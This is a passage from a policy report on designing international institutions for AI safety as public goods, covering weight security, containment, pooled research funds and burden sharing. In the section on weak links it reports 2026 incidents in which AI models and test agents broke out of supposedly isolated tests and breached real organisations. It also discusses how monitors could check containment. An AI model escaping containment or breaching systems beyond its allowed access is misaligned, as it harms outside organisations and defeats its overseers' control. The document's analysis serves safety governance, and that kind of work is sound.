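In *Conditional cooperation in two public goods games*, Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer found that players matched the contributions of the others when contributions were added together, but matched the lowest contribution in the weakest-link game. A monitor that publishes only average compliance would therefore omit the lowest level of compliance, which is the figure its members base their choices on.

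Monitoring can also support conditional promises. Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose that each player commit in advance to match the lowest contribution among the others. This promise is safe because the player never contributes more than any other player, and if everybody makes it, they can all reach the top level. They have in mind contracts written in computer code that move deposits automatically. States cannot put their security practices into a deposit, but they can write a treaty whose duties begin only when every holder on a named list has passed an inspection.

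Institutions that players set up help only partly. *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025) reports an experiment in which players could form a weak institution that took every decision by unanimity. They formed such institutions, which raised the minimum contribution, but not to the best level. *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis, 2025) found that coordination also improved when players bargained over their joint earnings instead of splitting them equally, since a group could then give a low contributor less. Members of an agreement can't give a careless state a smaller share of the world's safety, but they could give it less of something else, such as shared research.

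Group size may also limit this remedy. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) report that institutions with sanctions or binding commitments almost never formed in groups of eight or twelve people, unlike in groups of four. Their games used ordinary public goods, so the result may not fully apply here. It is still a reason to start with a few holders of dangerous models and add others later.

Doubt about others also affects how states spend their money. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in one country threatens the rest. A country that cannot rely on others to prevent an attack will probably spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Governments that distrust one another's AI companies may likewise spend on repairing their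 own networks. That is sensible for each government but does not reduce the danger at its source.

### Money or help in kind

A richer state can give a poorer one money or supply part of the poorer state's contribution directly, for example by sending engineers. Vicary and Sandler compared these options in *Weakest-link public goods* (2002) and, according to *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007), found that money can leave both states better off when they are equally efficient at producing the good.

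The answer changes when the donor can do the work at lower cost. In the example above, a matched unit is worth 4 to the two states together. If the poorer state produces its own half, the unit costs them 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, leaving a joint gain of 0.5. If the richer state's engineers can do the work in the poorer state at the same cost as at home, the unit costs 2 and the joint gain is 2. Help in kind is therefore better when the poorer state lacks the skill, and money is better when it has the skill but not the budget.

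Lei and colleagues also work out when a rich state would give money to a poorer one. In their model, each state wants to spend a fixed fraction a of its wealth on the good, and the richer one gives only if the poorer one holds less than a/(1 + a) of their combined wealth. If a is 10 per cent, the threshold is about 9 per cent. If the poorer state's share is above that, the richer state prefers to accept the lower level of the good.

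They then tested the two kinds of aid on 140 students in New Zealand. Most played 30 rounds in fixed pairs, in which the rich player held either 6.25 or 8.25 of 10 units of play money and the poor player held the rest. The amounts were set so that, in theory, money and help in kind would produce the same result. In practice, money led to more of the public good when the wealth gap was small, and help in kind led to more when it was large. When rich players could choose, they preferred help in kind at either gap, though it was not always in their interest.

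The aid in this experiment came without conditions, so poor players could spend the money on themselves. An agency that paid only for verified results would remove much of that temptation, and with it part of the advantage of in-kind help over cash. The finding is most useful where verification is weak and the recipient is far behind. Under those conditions, a government with almost no security staff would do better with equipment and people than with a grant.

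### Whether every weakest-link good needs enforcement

One defector can ruin a weakest-link good, but not all such goods need enforcement. The last country with smallpox could gain by eliminating it, and Barrett concludes from the figures that coordination should have been enough to eradicate the disease.

In 1967, smallpox still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people. Eradicating it was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world, including $722 million to India and $150 million to the United States. International assistance totalled $98 million over roughly ten years, and Barrett puts the benefits at 459 times that sum, at a discount rate of 3 per cent. The United States alone could have paid for all the assistance and recovered the money within a year.

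Even so, the campaign nearly failed. Some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease, and the poor countries where it remained paid two-thirds of the cost within their own borders. Only about a third of the outside money was compulsory, under a vote of the World Health Assembly. Voluntary gifts came in slowly, even when the Horn of Africa was the only place left with the disease. Barrett attributes this mostly to governments not understanding what they stood to gain, and he recommends showing each country its own return. A break in Sudan's civil war may also have been essential, and WHO had no power to bring one about.

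Unlike the work on any AI component, eradicating smallpox had an end. After the last case, countries could stop vaccinating and keep the savings, whereas a company that guards its model weights this year has to guard them next year as well. Antibiotic resistance is a closer parallel. Resistant strains that develop in one careless country spread to others, and Barrett notes that existing methods could stop this but that governments are doing very little. No country can finish the job with a final push and then save money by stopping.

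Coordination is enough if each contributor, once the others have done their part, gains more from raising the minimum than it spends. Containment may come close to meeting this condition, because an escaping system can damage its tester before anyone else. Weight security partly meets it, because a company does not want competitors to have its model. Safeguards against misuse meet it less often, because most victims are strangers to the provider, and a provider that refuses fewer requests may win customers.

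An agreement on weight security may need firmer enforcement than one on a strict weakest-link component. Weight security is a weaker-link component, so careful holders still do some good, and this gives the others room to free ride. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, each of two states can contribute up to two units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute two, each has a net gain of 4. A state that cuts its contribution to one unit then gains 4.5, because the benefit it loses is smaller than the cost it saves. Where each extra unit adds much less than the one before, matching stops being an equilibrium. One state ends up contributing one unit, for a net gain of 1, and the other contributes nothing, for a net gain of 3.

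Arce and Sandler suggest a way to soften the problem. An institution picks one of three plans at random, with equal chances, and privately tells each state how much to give. In one plan both states give two units, and in each of the others one state gives two and the other gives one. A state told to give two does not know what the other was told, and it cannot do better by disobeying. The average net gain is 3.67, compared with at most 3 for a state without the institution. The scheme depends on members not fully knowing one another's instructions, so it would be hard to combine with the full openness that removes doubt. Rival states would also have to trust whoever picked the plan.

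### Audits and access in aviation

Aviation safety combines monitoring, help and penalties. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets common standards, and since 1999 it has audited how well each state supervises its own aviation. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration has separately assessed whether other countries' aviation authorities meet ICAO standards, placing each authority in one of two categories. The penalty for being in the lower category is that the country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones.

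India was in the lower category from January 2014 to April 2015, about 14 months, and Mexico from May 2021 to September 2023, about 28 months. The FAA sent experts to help Mexico correct the faults. Mexican airlines could not expand in their most important foreign market during that time, so the government had a strong reason to accept the help.

The assessors have little work to do because they examine the national authority rather than every aircraft. The United States can also impose the penalty easily, since it loses little by refusing some new flights and protects its own passengers. Barrett argues that a threat has to be credible, meaning that the punishers gain by carrying it out, and severe, meaning that the target would rather comply than suffer it. Here the severity depends on how much access to the American market is worth to the target country. A country whose airlines never fly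 to the United States loses nothing from a bad grade, though its passengers still face the danger.

### When developers can move

A state that attracts AI companies with looser rules gains by contributing less than other states. Suppose it values each unit of the minimum contribution at 2, contributes at a cost of 1 per unit, and earns 1.5 from incoming developers for each unit by which it undercuts the others. Matching them earns it 1 per unit, so undercutting earns it 0.5 more. The state already has the means to contribute and knows what the others are doing, so training and monitoring would not change its choice, but a penalty of more than 0.5 per unit would.

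Fishing shows how moving outside an agreement's reach can defeat it. The International Convention for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas limits the catch, but Barrett explains that owners can avoid the limits by reflagging their boats. Outsiders also gain more from fishing as members conserve more fish. Members have banned imports from some countries that ignored the rules, which makes the threat credible, but the bans have had limited effect. The convention had only about 35 parties when Barrett wrote, so boats could sell their catch elsewhere, and a country with a large home market hardly needed to export. Strict AI rules could likewise make lax states more attractive to developers as other states tighten theirs.

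The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions had more force because the treaty took effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the restricted chemicals had ratified it. A country that stayed out therefore lost access to most of the market. From 1990 the members also paid the extra costs of developing countries that joined. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game. A trade penalty can therefore remove the incentive to free ride but leave states unsure whether others will take part, and each will help impose the penalty only if it expects enough others to join.

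Enforcement is a weaker-link good, according to Arce and Sandler, since a smuggler looks for the border with the fewest checks. If one member let a banned company sell its service, customers elsewhere would have a way to reach it. The rule should therefore apply to the model a company sells, not to where the company is headquartered, and members should apply it on the same date.

Two kinds of AI developer would escape such a penalty. One is a company that builds a dangerous system but doesn't sell it abroad, even though the model could harm other countries if it were stolen or escaped. The other is a company in a state with a very large domestic market, of which the clearest examples are the United States and China, both home to leading developers. The threat of losing market access can discipline a small state that wants to attract AI companies, but it would do little to hold these two to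 a standard. They would have to rely on the threat that each will stop complying if the other does, a threat that Barrett considers most credible between two parties.

### Who the weak links are

The AI incidents of 2026 happened outside the poor states where aid programmes look for weak links. Anthropic, a leading American developer, disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. In the same month, AI agents in a test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation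 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

These companies have money and skilled staff, so a lack of resources cannot be the main explanation. Developers also hire outside firms to run tests, and a contractor that serves several of them can repeat the same configuration error at each. The incidents do not prove that leading developers are less careful than others, because these developers test the most capable systems and disclosed what happened, while a smaller company might not have noticed or reported a similar escape. But an institution that spent its whole budget on poorer states would not have prevented either breach.

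Safeguards have more possible weak links. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. If the lag is still that short, a standard that binds only the few leading companies covers a given dangerous ability for about three months. After that, other companies have it too, and some will publish their models' weights.

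Health workers abandoned the campaign to eradicate yellow fever after they discovered that monkeys in the border regions of Brazil carried the disease, so work among people alone could not eliminate it. Similarly, an agreement between AI providers cannot control copies of a published model. The standard should therefore apply to any company or state that is about to have a model above a set level of ability, regardless of its location or income.

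### Designs for three components

The table sets out one possible design for each component.

| Component | Who has to meet the standard | What a monitor checks | Help for those who lack the means | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Every holder of a model above the set level, including cloud providers | Whether hired attackers can steal the weights | Security equipment and software that the recipient can inspect | Other developers and cloud providers stop sharing models with the holder |
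| Safeguards against misuse | Every provider of a model that could give serious help with an attack | How the service answers dangerous requests from ordinary accounts | Shared filters and lists of known evasion tricks | Members close their markets to the service |
| Containment during testing | Everyone who tests capable systems, including contractors and AI safety institutes | Network connections and logs of the test machines | A ready-made isolated test environment | Tests stop until the tester has fixed the fault |

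The FAA can publish its grades of how well countries supervise their airlines because nobody can exploit that information, but a public list of the AI companies that guard their weights worst would help thieves choose targets. The monitor should therefore tell members only whether every holder has passed, and give each holder's detailed results to that holder and its government. A holder that fails would get a fixed period to improve before the other members learn its name.

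Rival states will not let each other's inspectors near their best models. But they could agree on a method for staged thefts, let each government use its own testers, and exchange the results along with enough of the records to make cheating hard. The staged thefts should also target staff and suppliers. Varian points out in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that a system's reliability can depend on the least effort that anyone makes, so strong security around a model does little if a thief can reach it through a supplier's laptop. Rival states are also suspicious of help in kind because it may contain a backdoor, which is a reason to offer equipment whose design the recipient can examine.

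Safeguards are the easiest of the three to monitor. Anyone can open an account, send a set of dangerous requests and record the answers without the provider's cooperation. The tests have to change often, or a provider might block only the known requests. Small providers may fail because they have no specialists, and shared filters would solve much of that. A provider that keeps failing after it has the filters is probably gaining customers by being lax, and members should then close their markets to it. Certifying whole countries, as in aviation, could make this simpler.

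Containment happens inside companies, where outsiders see nothing until something escapes. A duty to keep tests "adequately isolated" would be as hard to check as the old limits on oil discharges from tankers. A requirement for particular equipment, such as test machines with no physical connection to the internet, is closer to the requirement for separate ballast tanks that solved the tanker problem, because an inspector can see whether the equipment is there. For tests that need a live connection, the standard could require a second organisation to approve the configuration and monitor the traffic during the test.

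Most testers would gain from meeting such a standard. Those that fall short will most likely do so through haste or error, and a ready-made environment addresses both more cheaply than a fine. The penalty in the table is therefore mild. A suspension that lasts until the fault is fixed delays a careful company by a few days and a careless one for longer. Competition could still push a company to hide an escape to keep its schedule, so the standard should require testers to send their logs to the monitor while the test is running, before anyone knows whether it has gone wrong.

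## Designing for best-shot components: pooled funding and joint research centres

Progress on alignment methods and new ways of evaluating AI systems depends mainly on the strongest single effort. An institution for these components therefore needs to ensure that someone makes a strong enough effort and shares the result, but it does not need to raise the minimum effort that each participant makes.

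### When one state will pay

Suppose a research project costs 100 and is certain to succeed, and that three states value the result at 60, 50 and 40. No state will pay for it alone, because even the one that values it most would lose 40. Together they value it at 150, so they would gain 50 in total by sharing the cost.

The project therefore fails Barrett's test for a good that one country will supply unprompted. His chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods also covers this harder case. If C is the cost, and B₁, B₂ and so on are the benefits to each country, starting with the largest, no country will act alone when

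B₁ < C < B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ

All of them could still be better off if they coordinate their contributions, and Barrett thinks they probably will. If the cost C is greater than the combined benefits, the world is better off without the good.

The three states could split the cost in proportion to their benefits, paying 40, 33 and 27. This agreement is insecure because the states that value the result at 60 and 50 could together pay the whole 100 and still gain 10. Knowing this, the third state may refuse to pay and hope to get its benefit of 40 for free.

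If the project cost 115 instead, no two states could fund it without a loss. Each state would know that its refusal would end the project, so none could free ride, although their total gain would be only 35. In this respect, a project that needs every member's contribution is easier to finance than a cheaper one that some members could fund without the others.

States can create similar pressure by making their pledges conditional, so that nobody pays unless the pledges cover the full cost. No state then loses money on a project that fails to start, but a state may still be tempted to hold out if the others are likely to make up the difference.

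### Who volunteers

Now suppose the project costs only 30 and each of several states values the result at 60. Each state would pay for it alone if it were sure that no other state would, but would prefer another state to pay. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

A state that pays gains 60 − 30 = 30 for certain. A state that waits gains 60 if another state pays and nothing otherwise, so it has no preference between paying and waiting when the chance that another state will pay is exactly a half. If all the states choose at random with the probability that produces this balance, the chance that nobody pays is

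(cost ÷ benefit)^(n ÷ (n − 1))

where n is the number of states.

| States able to pay | Chance that each one pays | Chance that nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

Adding capable states therefore makes it more likely that no state supplies the good. An institution can solve the problem cheaply by naming one state to do the work and having the others share the cost. With ten states, each would pay 3 for a result it values at 60.

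The state with the most to gain is the most likely to volunteer. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers may form a "privileged group", meaning states with enough resources and motive to supply a good whatever the others do. They add that powers acting alone could worsen the race between them.

### One effort or several

Research can fail, which raises the question of how many efforts to fund. If n independent efforts each have a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

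1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one well-funded effort has a 30 per cent chance.

| Plan | Total budget | Chance for each effort | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One effort | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Three efforts, each with a full budget | 3 | 30% | 66% |
| Three efforts sharing one budget | 1 | 10% | 27% |
| Three efforts sharing one budget, at break-even | 1 | 11.2% | 30% |

Three full efforts are more likely to succeed than one, but they cost three times as much. If the budget is fixed, splitting it three ways is worthwhile only if each smaller effort has more than about an 11 per cent chance of success. That is slightly more than a third of the original chance, because sometimes two efforts succeed when one would have been enough. In a better-shot component, a second success also has value, so the break-even chance is slightly lower, falling to 10 per cent if a second method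 is worth as much as the first.

Whether to fund one large effort or several smaller ones therefore depends on how much an effort's chance of success falls when it has less money. A particle collider that was only a third built would discover nothing. A small team with a good idea might still have a 20 per cent chance of success on a third of the budget, and with three such teams, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 49 per cent. This assumes that the teams' chances are independent. Teams that try the same idea will tend to fail together, and in the extreme case three have no better chance than one.

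The same arithmetic gives a strong argument for pooling money, because a state that willingly pays for research by itself may still pay for too few attempts. Suppose a success is worth 400, 350 and 250 to three states, or 1,000 in total, and each full effort costs 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of success. The state with the most to gain will pay for one effort, which is worth 120 to it. A second effort helps only if the first fails, so it adds 21 percentage points to the chance of success. That is worth 84 to the same state, less than the effort costs, so it will not pay for it. To the three states together, the second effort is worth 210, the third 147, the fourth 103 and the fifth 72. They should therefore fund four, which would raise the chance of success from 30 to 76 per cent.

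### Which case alignment research resembles

Nobody seems to have measured how an alignment research project's chance of success changes with its size, so the evidence is indirect. In favour of concentrating research, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that researchers working side by side in a large project would exchange information more quickly. Some experiments also need very large models, which few universities can afford.

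Other evidence favours several smaller efforts. An analysis from Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that data centres are modular, so a laboratory can add processors gradually instead of building one enormous machine. It also suggests that AI safety may need more distributed initiatives than particle physics does, partly because some risks appear only when people use a system for a particular purpose. Ho and colleagues themselves note that much of the work does not need the newest models. Researchers can develop evaluations by sending requests to a model from outside. They need a model's weights to study its inner workings, but an older model may be enough.

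OpenAI has acknowledged that current safety techniques will not scale to much more powerful systems, which is a reason to fund several approaches instead of one. Alignment research probably benefits from several separate efforts when researchers are looking for ideas, and from one large effort when they have to test an idea on the most advanced models. A joint centre could support both by letting separate teams pursue competing approaches on shared equipment.

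### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues modelled their AI Safety Project on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The project would do technical research on making advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. Unlike CERN and ITER, it would not have to be purely intergovernmental, because much of the expertise is in companies and civil society.

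They expect the US and UK governments, leading developers and civil society groups to start it, because opinions about AI risks vary between countries. Membership would widen later, so that developers around the world would recognise and use the results. They do not propose a budget.

The project's weakest point is probably its access to models, which it would get through agreements with leading developers. Visiting researchers might copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers or learn enough about its design to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, dividing information between teams and reviewing results internally. But restricting membership conflicts with their aim of broad participation, and they don't fully resolve this. One solution would be to let every member see the findings but allow only vetted staff to handle the models.

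Under the proposed sharing rule, the project would publish findings that matter for safety, while members would jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. This gives states a private reason to join, because a state that stays out gets the safety findings but not the licences. It also gives members a reason to classify borderline results as commercial, so someone with no stake in the licences should decide.

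The project could also take safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold posts at both. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also recommends this, and warns that a joint project might weaken leading companies' incentive to do their own safety research.

### Designs for a CERN for AI

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers several kinds of institution. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a centre that supplies computing power to any large AI project, a centre that applies AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research, and a centre for AI safety. Only the third would be designed mainly for the best-shot components of AI safety.

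In July 2024, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does, according to *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, an article by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The think tank's main aim in the article is to help Europe catch up with the United States and China, which is a different goal from supplying a global public good.

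The think tank has also published the most detailed design. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its first members would be countries of the European Union (EU) and the European Economic Area, along with partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. It would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, mostly from the EU, member countries and private partners. It would also earn money by licensing technology and renting out computing power.

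A board of national representatives would control the institution. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest weighting votes partly by each country's investment and requiring a weighted supermajority for major decisions. The board would set strategy and leave daily decisions to managers, because countries that controlled individual grants might favour their own industries.

The design would fund several research programmes in parallel. Each programme's director would spend three months defending a plan to managers and outside experts, then have considerable freedom for five to seven years. Less sensitive programmes would work through universities and companies across Europe, while programmes with dangerous applications would almost always keep their staff in secure central facilities. This arrangement suits a better-shot component because it pools expensive equipment without committing everyone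 to one idea. The think tank's earlier report, *CERN for AI*, likewise called for "multiple, targeted, research bets", with a single hub for staff and up to five separate hubs for computing.

The centre would train its own models, so it would not depend entirely on companies for access. It would publish the weights of the least dangerous models, license the weights of riskier ones to approved firms, and keep the most dangerous ones on its own computers, where customers could use them only through a controlled service.

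In *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), published by the university association CESAER, computer scientists Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for a single centre that combines talent, infrastructure and long-term public funding. They warn against diluting the CERN model by distributing computing investments. Their argument is compatible with a portfolio of ideas, since one site can house several competing teams.

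A centre that builds models also has to keep up with companies that spend far more. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it would remain two or three generations behind unless the companies paused. This is only one writer's opinion, but if the centre's models do lag far behind, its researchers will still need the companies' help to study the newest dangers. The writer also argues that a research centre does little where the main obstacle is a lack of enforcement, which fits the distinction between best-shot and weakest-link components.

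### A consortium to build advanced AI

Some proposals would have states build the most advanced AI together to make its development safer. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaign proposal, cites CERN as a model but draws more on the Baruch Plan, the United States' 1946 proposal to the UN for international control of atomic energy. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further by proposing a consortium that would be the only body permitted to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a moratorium on everyone else. Member states would fund the consortium together and share the benefits among themselves, and it would keep its work highly secure.

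*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that a joint institution could make development safer more efficiently if each additional developer brings a large risk of its own. Suppose five developers each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident or theft in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 23 per cent. Replacing all five with one joint developer that has the same 5 per cent risk would reduce the chance to 5 per cent. If the joint developer were added to the other five instead, the chance would rise to about 26 per cent.

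The consortium therefore helps only if it replaces most other developers, which requires restraint from every state and company able to build advanced systems. Pooling the research budget would not produce that restraint. A consortium would also remove the variety that makes several independent efforts valuable, unless it deliberately kept rival teams.

### Pooled research funds

Governments have already begun to pool money for alignment research on a much smaller scale. On 30 July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) started the Alignment Project, which *Announcing the Alignment Project* described as a global fund of over £15 million. In February 2026 the fund reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK government announced the increase and the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international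 coalition to safeguard AI development*. A second round was to follow.

The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, listed public bodies, charities and companies as members, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British research funders, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. Typical grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and the first round averaged about £450,000 per project. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the fund also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits and a route to private venture capital.

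Members do not have to put all their money into one account. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme was paying for projects by Canadian researchers within the scheme. Funding domestic researchers is easier to defend to taxpayers than sending money abroad, but it limits the benefit of pooling, because a country that funds only its own researchers may pass over a better proposal from elsewhere. A common fund could let each country support its own researchers first but reserve part of the money for the best remaining proposals from any country.

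The Centre for Future Generations' design would cost roughly a thousand times as much as the first round of the Alignment Project, but it would pay for building advanced models, while the Alignment Project funds research grants. A small fund is a sensible way to look for ideas, and it may achieve much more per pound if small efforts are nearly as likely to succeed as large ones. But a £1 million grant would not pay for training or repeatedly testing a leading model, so the fund's members would need another arrangement for promising methods that require this.

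### CERN's cash and ITER's parts

Barrett classes both CERN and ITER as projects that probably no single country would find worth paying for alone, although countries gain from them jointly. Their members solved this funding problem with different budget rules.

CERN's members contribute money on a scale that reflects their recent national income, so the laboratory can buy what it needs and plan its equipment as a whole. Each member has one vote in CERN's council, including Germany, which pays about a fifth of the contributions. Chatham House credits this arrangement with stopping any one state from dominating. Members have sometimes cut their payments, as in 1996, when they did so under pressure from Germany and CERN borrowed money to continue building its Large Hadron Collider.

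ITER's seven members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each. Members make around nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, by manufacturing parts of the reactor and shipping them to France. Each member wanted its own industry to learn how to make the advanced components, so several members make different parts of the same system.

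In 2006 ITER's members expected the reactor to start running in about 2016. In 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034 and estimated an additional cost of about €5 billion. The system of in-kind contributions was one cause because it made coordination harder, but the engineering is also extremely difficult. Engineers found defects in large pieces of the reactor after delivery and had to repair them. The treaty also could not prevent the US Congress from removing almost all of the country's ITER money from the 2008 budget.

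ITER's construction is partly a weakest-link process within a best-shot project, because the reactor cannot start until every essential part works. If seven suppliers each independently have a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time, the chance that they all do is 48 per cent. A joint AI centre should therefore avoid dividing a single system among national suppliers. Computing power is a safer contribution in kind, because a centre that loses one member's processors can run fewer experiments or rent replacements.

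A joint AI centre also has less time to get started than a fusion project does. Ho and colleagues observe that models at the frontier a year earlier may already be outdated and widely available. If a centre took ten years to build, the field would have changed by the time it opened. Renting computing power and hiring teams before constructing a permanent site would reduce this risk, though renting may cost more over time.

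CERN's openness is harder to copy. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work. Particle physicists can follow these rules without much danger, but a centre that studied advanced AI would discover weaknesses in existing systems and ways to make new ones more capable. It would need a written rule for withholding results, with a date for reviewing each decision. Otherwise its members could gradually come to withhold results for their own advantage, and the research would no longer be a public good.

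### What developers already supply

Leading developers already do much of the research that a joint centre would fund, because a better-aligned system is also a better product (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023, *Safeguarding the safeguards*). Companies will pay for much of that work anyway, so public money spent on it may add little or replace private money.

If a company spends 9 units on a best-shot component and a public centre spends 4 on the same approach, the centre adds nothing. If the company responds by cutting its spending to 7, the public money has made the result worse. Blomquist and colleagues describe a related problem. Companies may invest less if governments treat safety as a public good that companies have to share, because each company pays the full cost of advances that also help its competitors.

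Guest and colleagues recommend that public institutions start with work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it improves the product. Companies have less reason to pay for such work, so a joint fund has a clear role. A public institution could also fund approaches that companies have neglected, which would provide the independent attempts the portfolio calculation requires.

AI systems have begun to do some of the research themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on automated alignment researchers, AI agents that carry out alignment research. Such agents could weaken the case for a joint centre that mainly offers a large staff, since a company with enough processors could run many of them at once. They would also make computing power and access to the best models more important, and companies have the most of both.

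Many AI agents may amount to few independent efforts, because copies of one model have the same training and may overlook the same problem. If 100 agents follow one approach with a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance of success stays near 30 per cent. Using different models from different developers would help, and so would human teams with other ideas. Researchers also need a way to check results from a system whose reliability is itself in question. A joint centre could do that checking even if companies made most of the discoveries.

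### When safety results advance capabilities

Guest and colleagues describe several ways the safety-capability paradox could undermine a research fund. More useful systems can speed up further AI research, alignment work can produce insights that improve capabilities, and recipients can divert resources meant for safety. Progress can also make companies more eager to build advanced systems. Guest and colleagues therefore measure success by how much safeguards progress relative to capabilities, so a fund could produce good research and still leave the world less safe.

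Even a method that only reduces accidents can do harm if it does not reduce them enough. Suppose a developer would earn 10 by releasing a system, and an accident would cost the world 100, of which the developer would bear 20. Leaving aside the benefits to users, the developer will release the system if the chance of an accident is below 50 per cent, but the world gains only if it is below 10 per cent. If alignment research reduces the chance from 60 to 40 per cent, the developer will release the system, and the expected result for the world falls from zero to 10 − 40 = −30. Guest and colleagues call the range in which the developer gains but the world loses the "dangerous valley". They suggest licences that let a regulator block a release in this range, so a research fund works better alongside enforcement.

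Some safety work carries less of this risk. Blomquist and colleagues count tools for detecting harmful content, incident response procedures, and basic controls such as shutdown mechanisms as work that researchers can separate from capabilities. A joint centre could share these widely from the start. Blomquist and colleagues say that work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising more powerful systems, may advance general capabilities. For results of that kind, Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes.

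Restricted sharing also carries a risk, because withholding a safety method from a reckless developer leaves its system less safe. The members would have to weigh the harm the method could prevent against the extra power it would give the developer. They could sometimes avoid the choice by giving the developer a finished tool without the research behind it.

### What pooling would add

Money is the easiest input to pool, but a joint institution would add more by combining computing power, access to models and independence from the companies it studies.

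| Who does the research | Computing power | Access to leading models | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer | Large | Full, but usually only to its own | None |
| A university team | Usually small | Mostly through public services | Usually high, unless a developer pays |
| The Alignment Project's grant holders | Modest, with cloud credits | Depends on separate agreements | Partial, since developers help fund the project |
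| A joint centre | As large as its budget allows | Through agreements, or from its own models | High if governments pay and control the agenda |

Computing power is expensive, but one rich state or company could buy it without a treaty. Pooling helps mainly by paying for more independent attempts than any one state or company would fund, and by giving good researchers in poorer countries access to the equipment. A pooled purchase would have to be large to make a difference. The £5 million in credits that the Alignment Project offered would be useful to university teams, but is tiny beside what leading developers spend on computing.

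Model access is scarcer because money alone may not buy it. Chatham House suggests that a joint centre could be uniquely placed to negotiate access to several companies' systems and compare them in ways no single company could. It also notes that companies' voluntary promises of access may mean little without legal requirements. The governments funding the centre could make access a condition of their contracts with developers, and they would have more bargaining power together than alone. Staff could study the most sensitive models inside the companies' facilities, so the centre would not need to hold copies.

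Independence is the one input that leading developers cannot supply. A company has a commercial interest in finding that its own methods work, and outsiders may doubt even an honest result. Chatham House traces CERN's protection from political pressure to its legal status and direct government funding. An AI centre would need similar protection from companies. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and other developers also contributed. These contributions do not show that developers influenced the grants, but a larger fund could cap their combined share and exclude them from choosing projects that test their own methods.

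## Designing for summation components: sharing the burden

Running safety tests on many AI systems and collecting reports of failures are summation components, because a unit of work helps about equally no matter who does it. An institution for these components has to secure enough work in total, so its main problem is deciding how to share the burden.

### The shortfall

Suppose four states share the results of a testing programme. Each values the next unit of testing at 40 − X, where X is the number of units already supplied, and a unit costs 20. States acting separately stop buying when the next unit is worth only its cost to the buyer:

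40 − X = 20, so X = 20

But each unit benefits all four states. Together they would do best to continue until its value to the whole group equals its cost:

4 × (40 − X) = 20, so X = 35

If the states split the cost equally, each has a net gain of 500 at 20 units and 612.5 at 35. But they stop at 20, because a state that bought one more would pay 20 for slightly less than 20 in benefit, while the other three would get the same benefit without paying. The gap widens with more states. Ten such states would still supply 20 units, but their best total would be 38.

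### When some states cooperate

Suppose two of the four states agree to raise their contributions from 5 units to 10 each. The other two can now stop contributing, and the total is still 20. To raise the total above 20, the pair has to supply all of it. The best total for the pair is 30, where 2 × (40 − X) = 20, but each then gains less than it did without the agreement.

| States in the agreement | Units supplied | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
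|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | 500 |
| Two | 30 | 450 | 750 |
| Three | 33⅓ | 556 | 778 |
| Four | 35 | 613 | – |

An agreement among all four is best for the group, but any member would gain 778 instead of 613 by leaving while the others kept to it.

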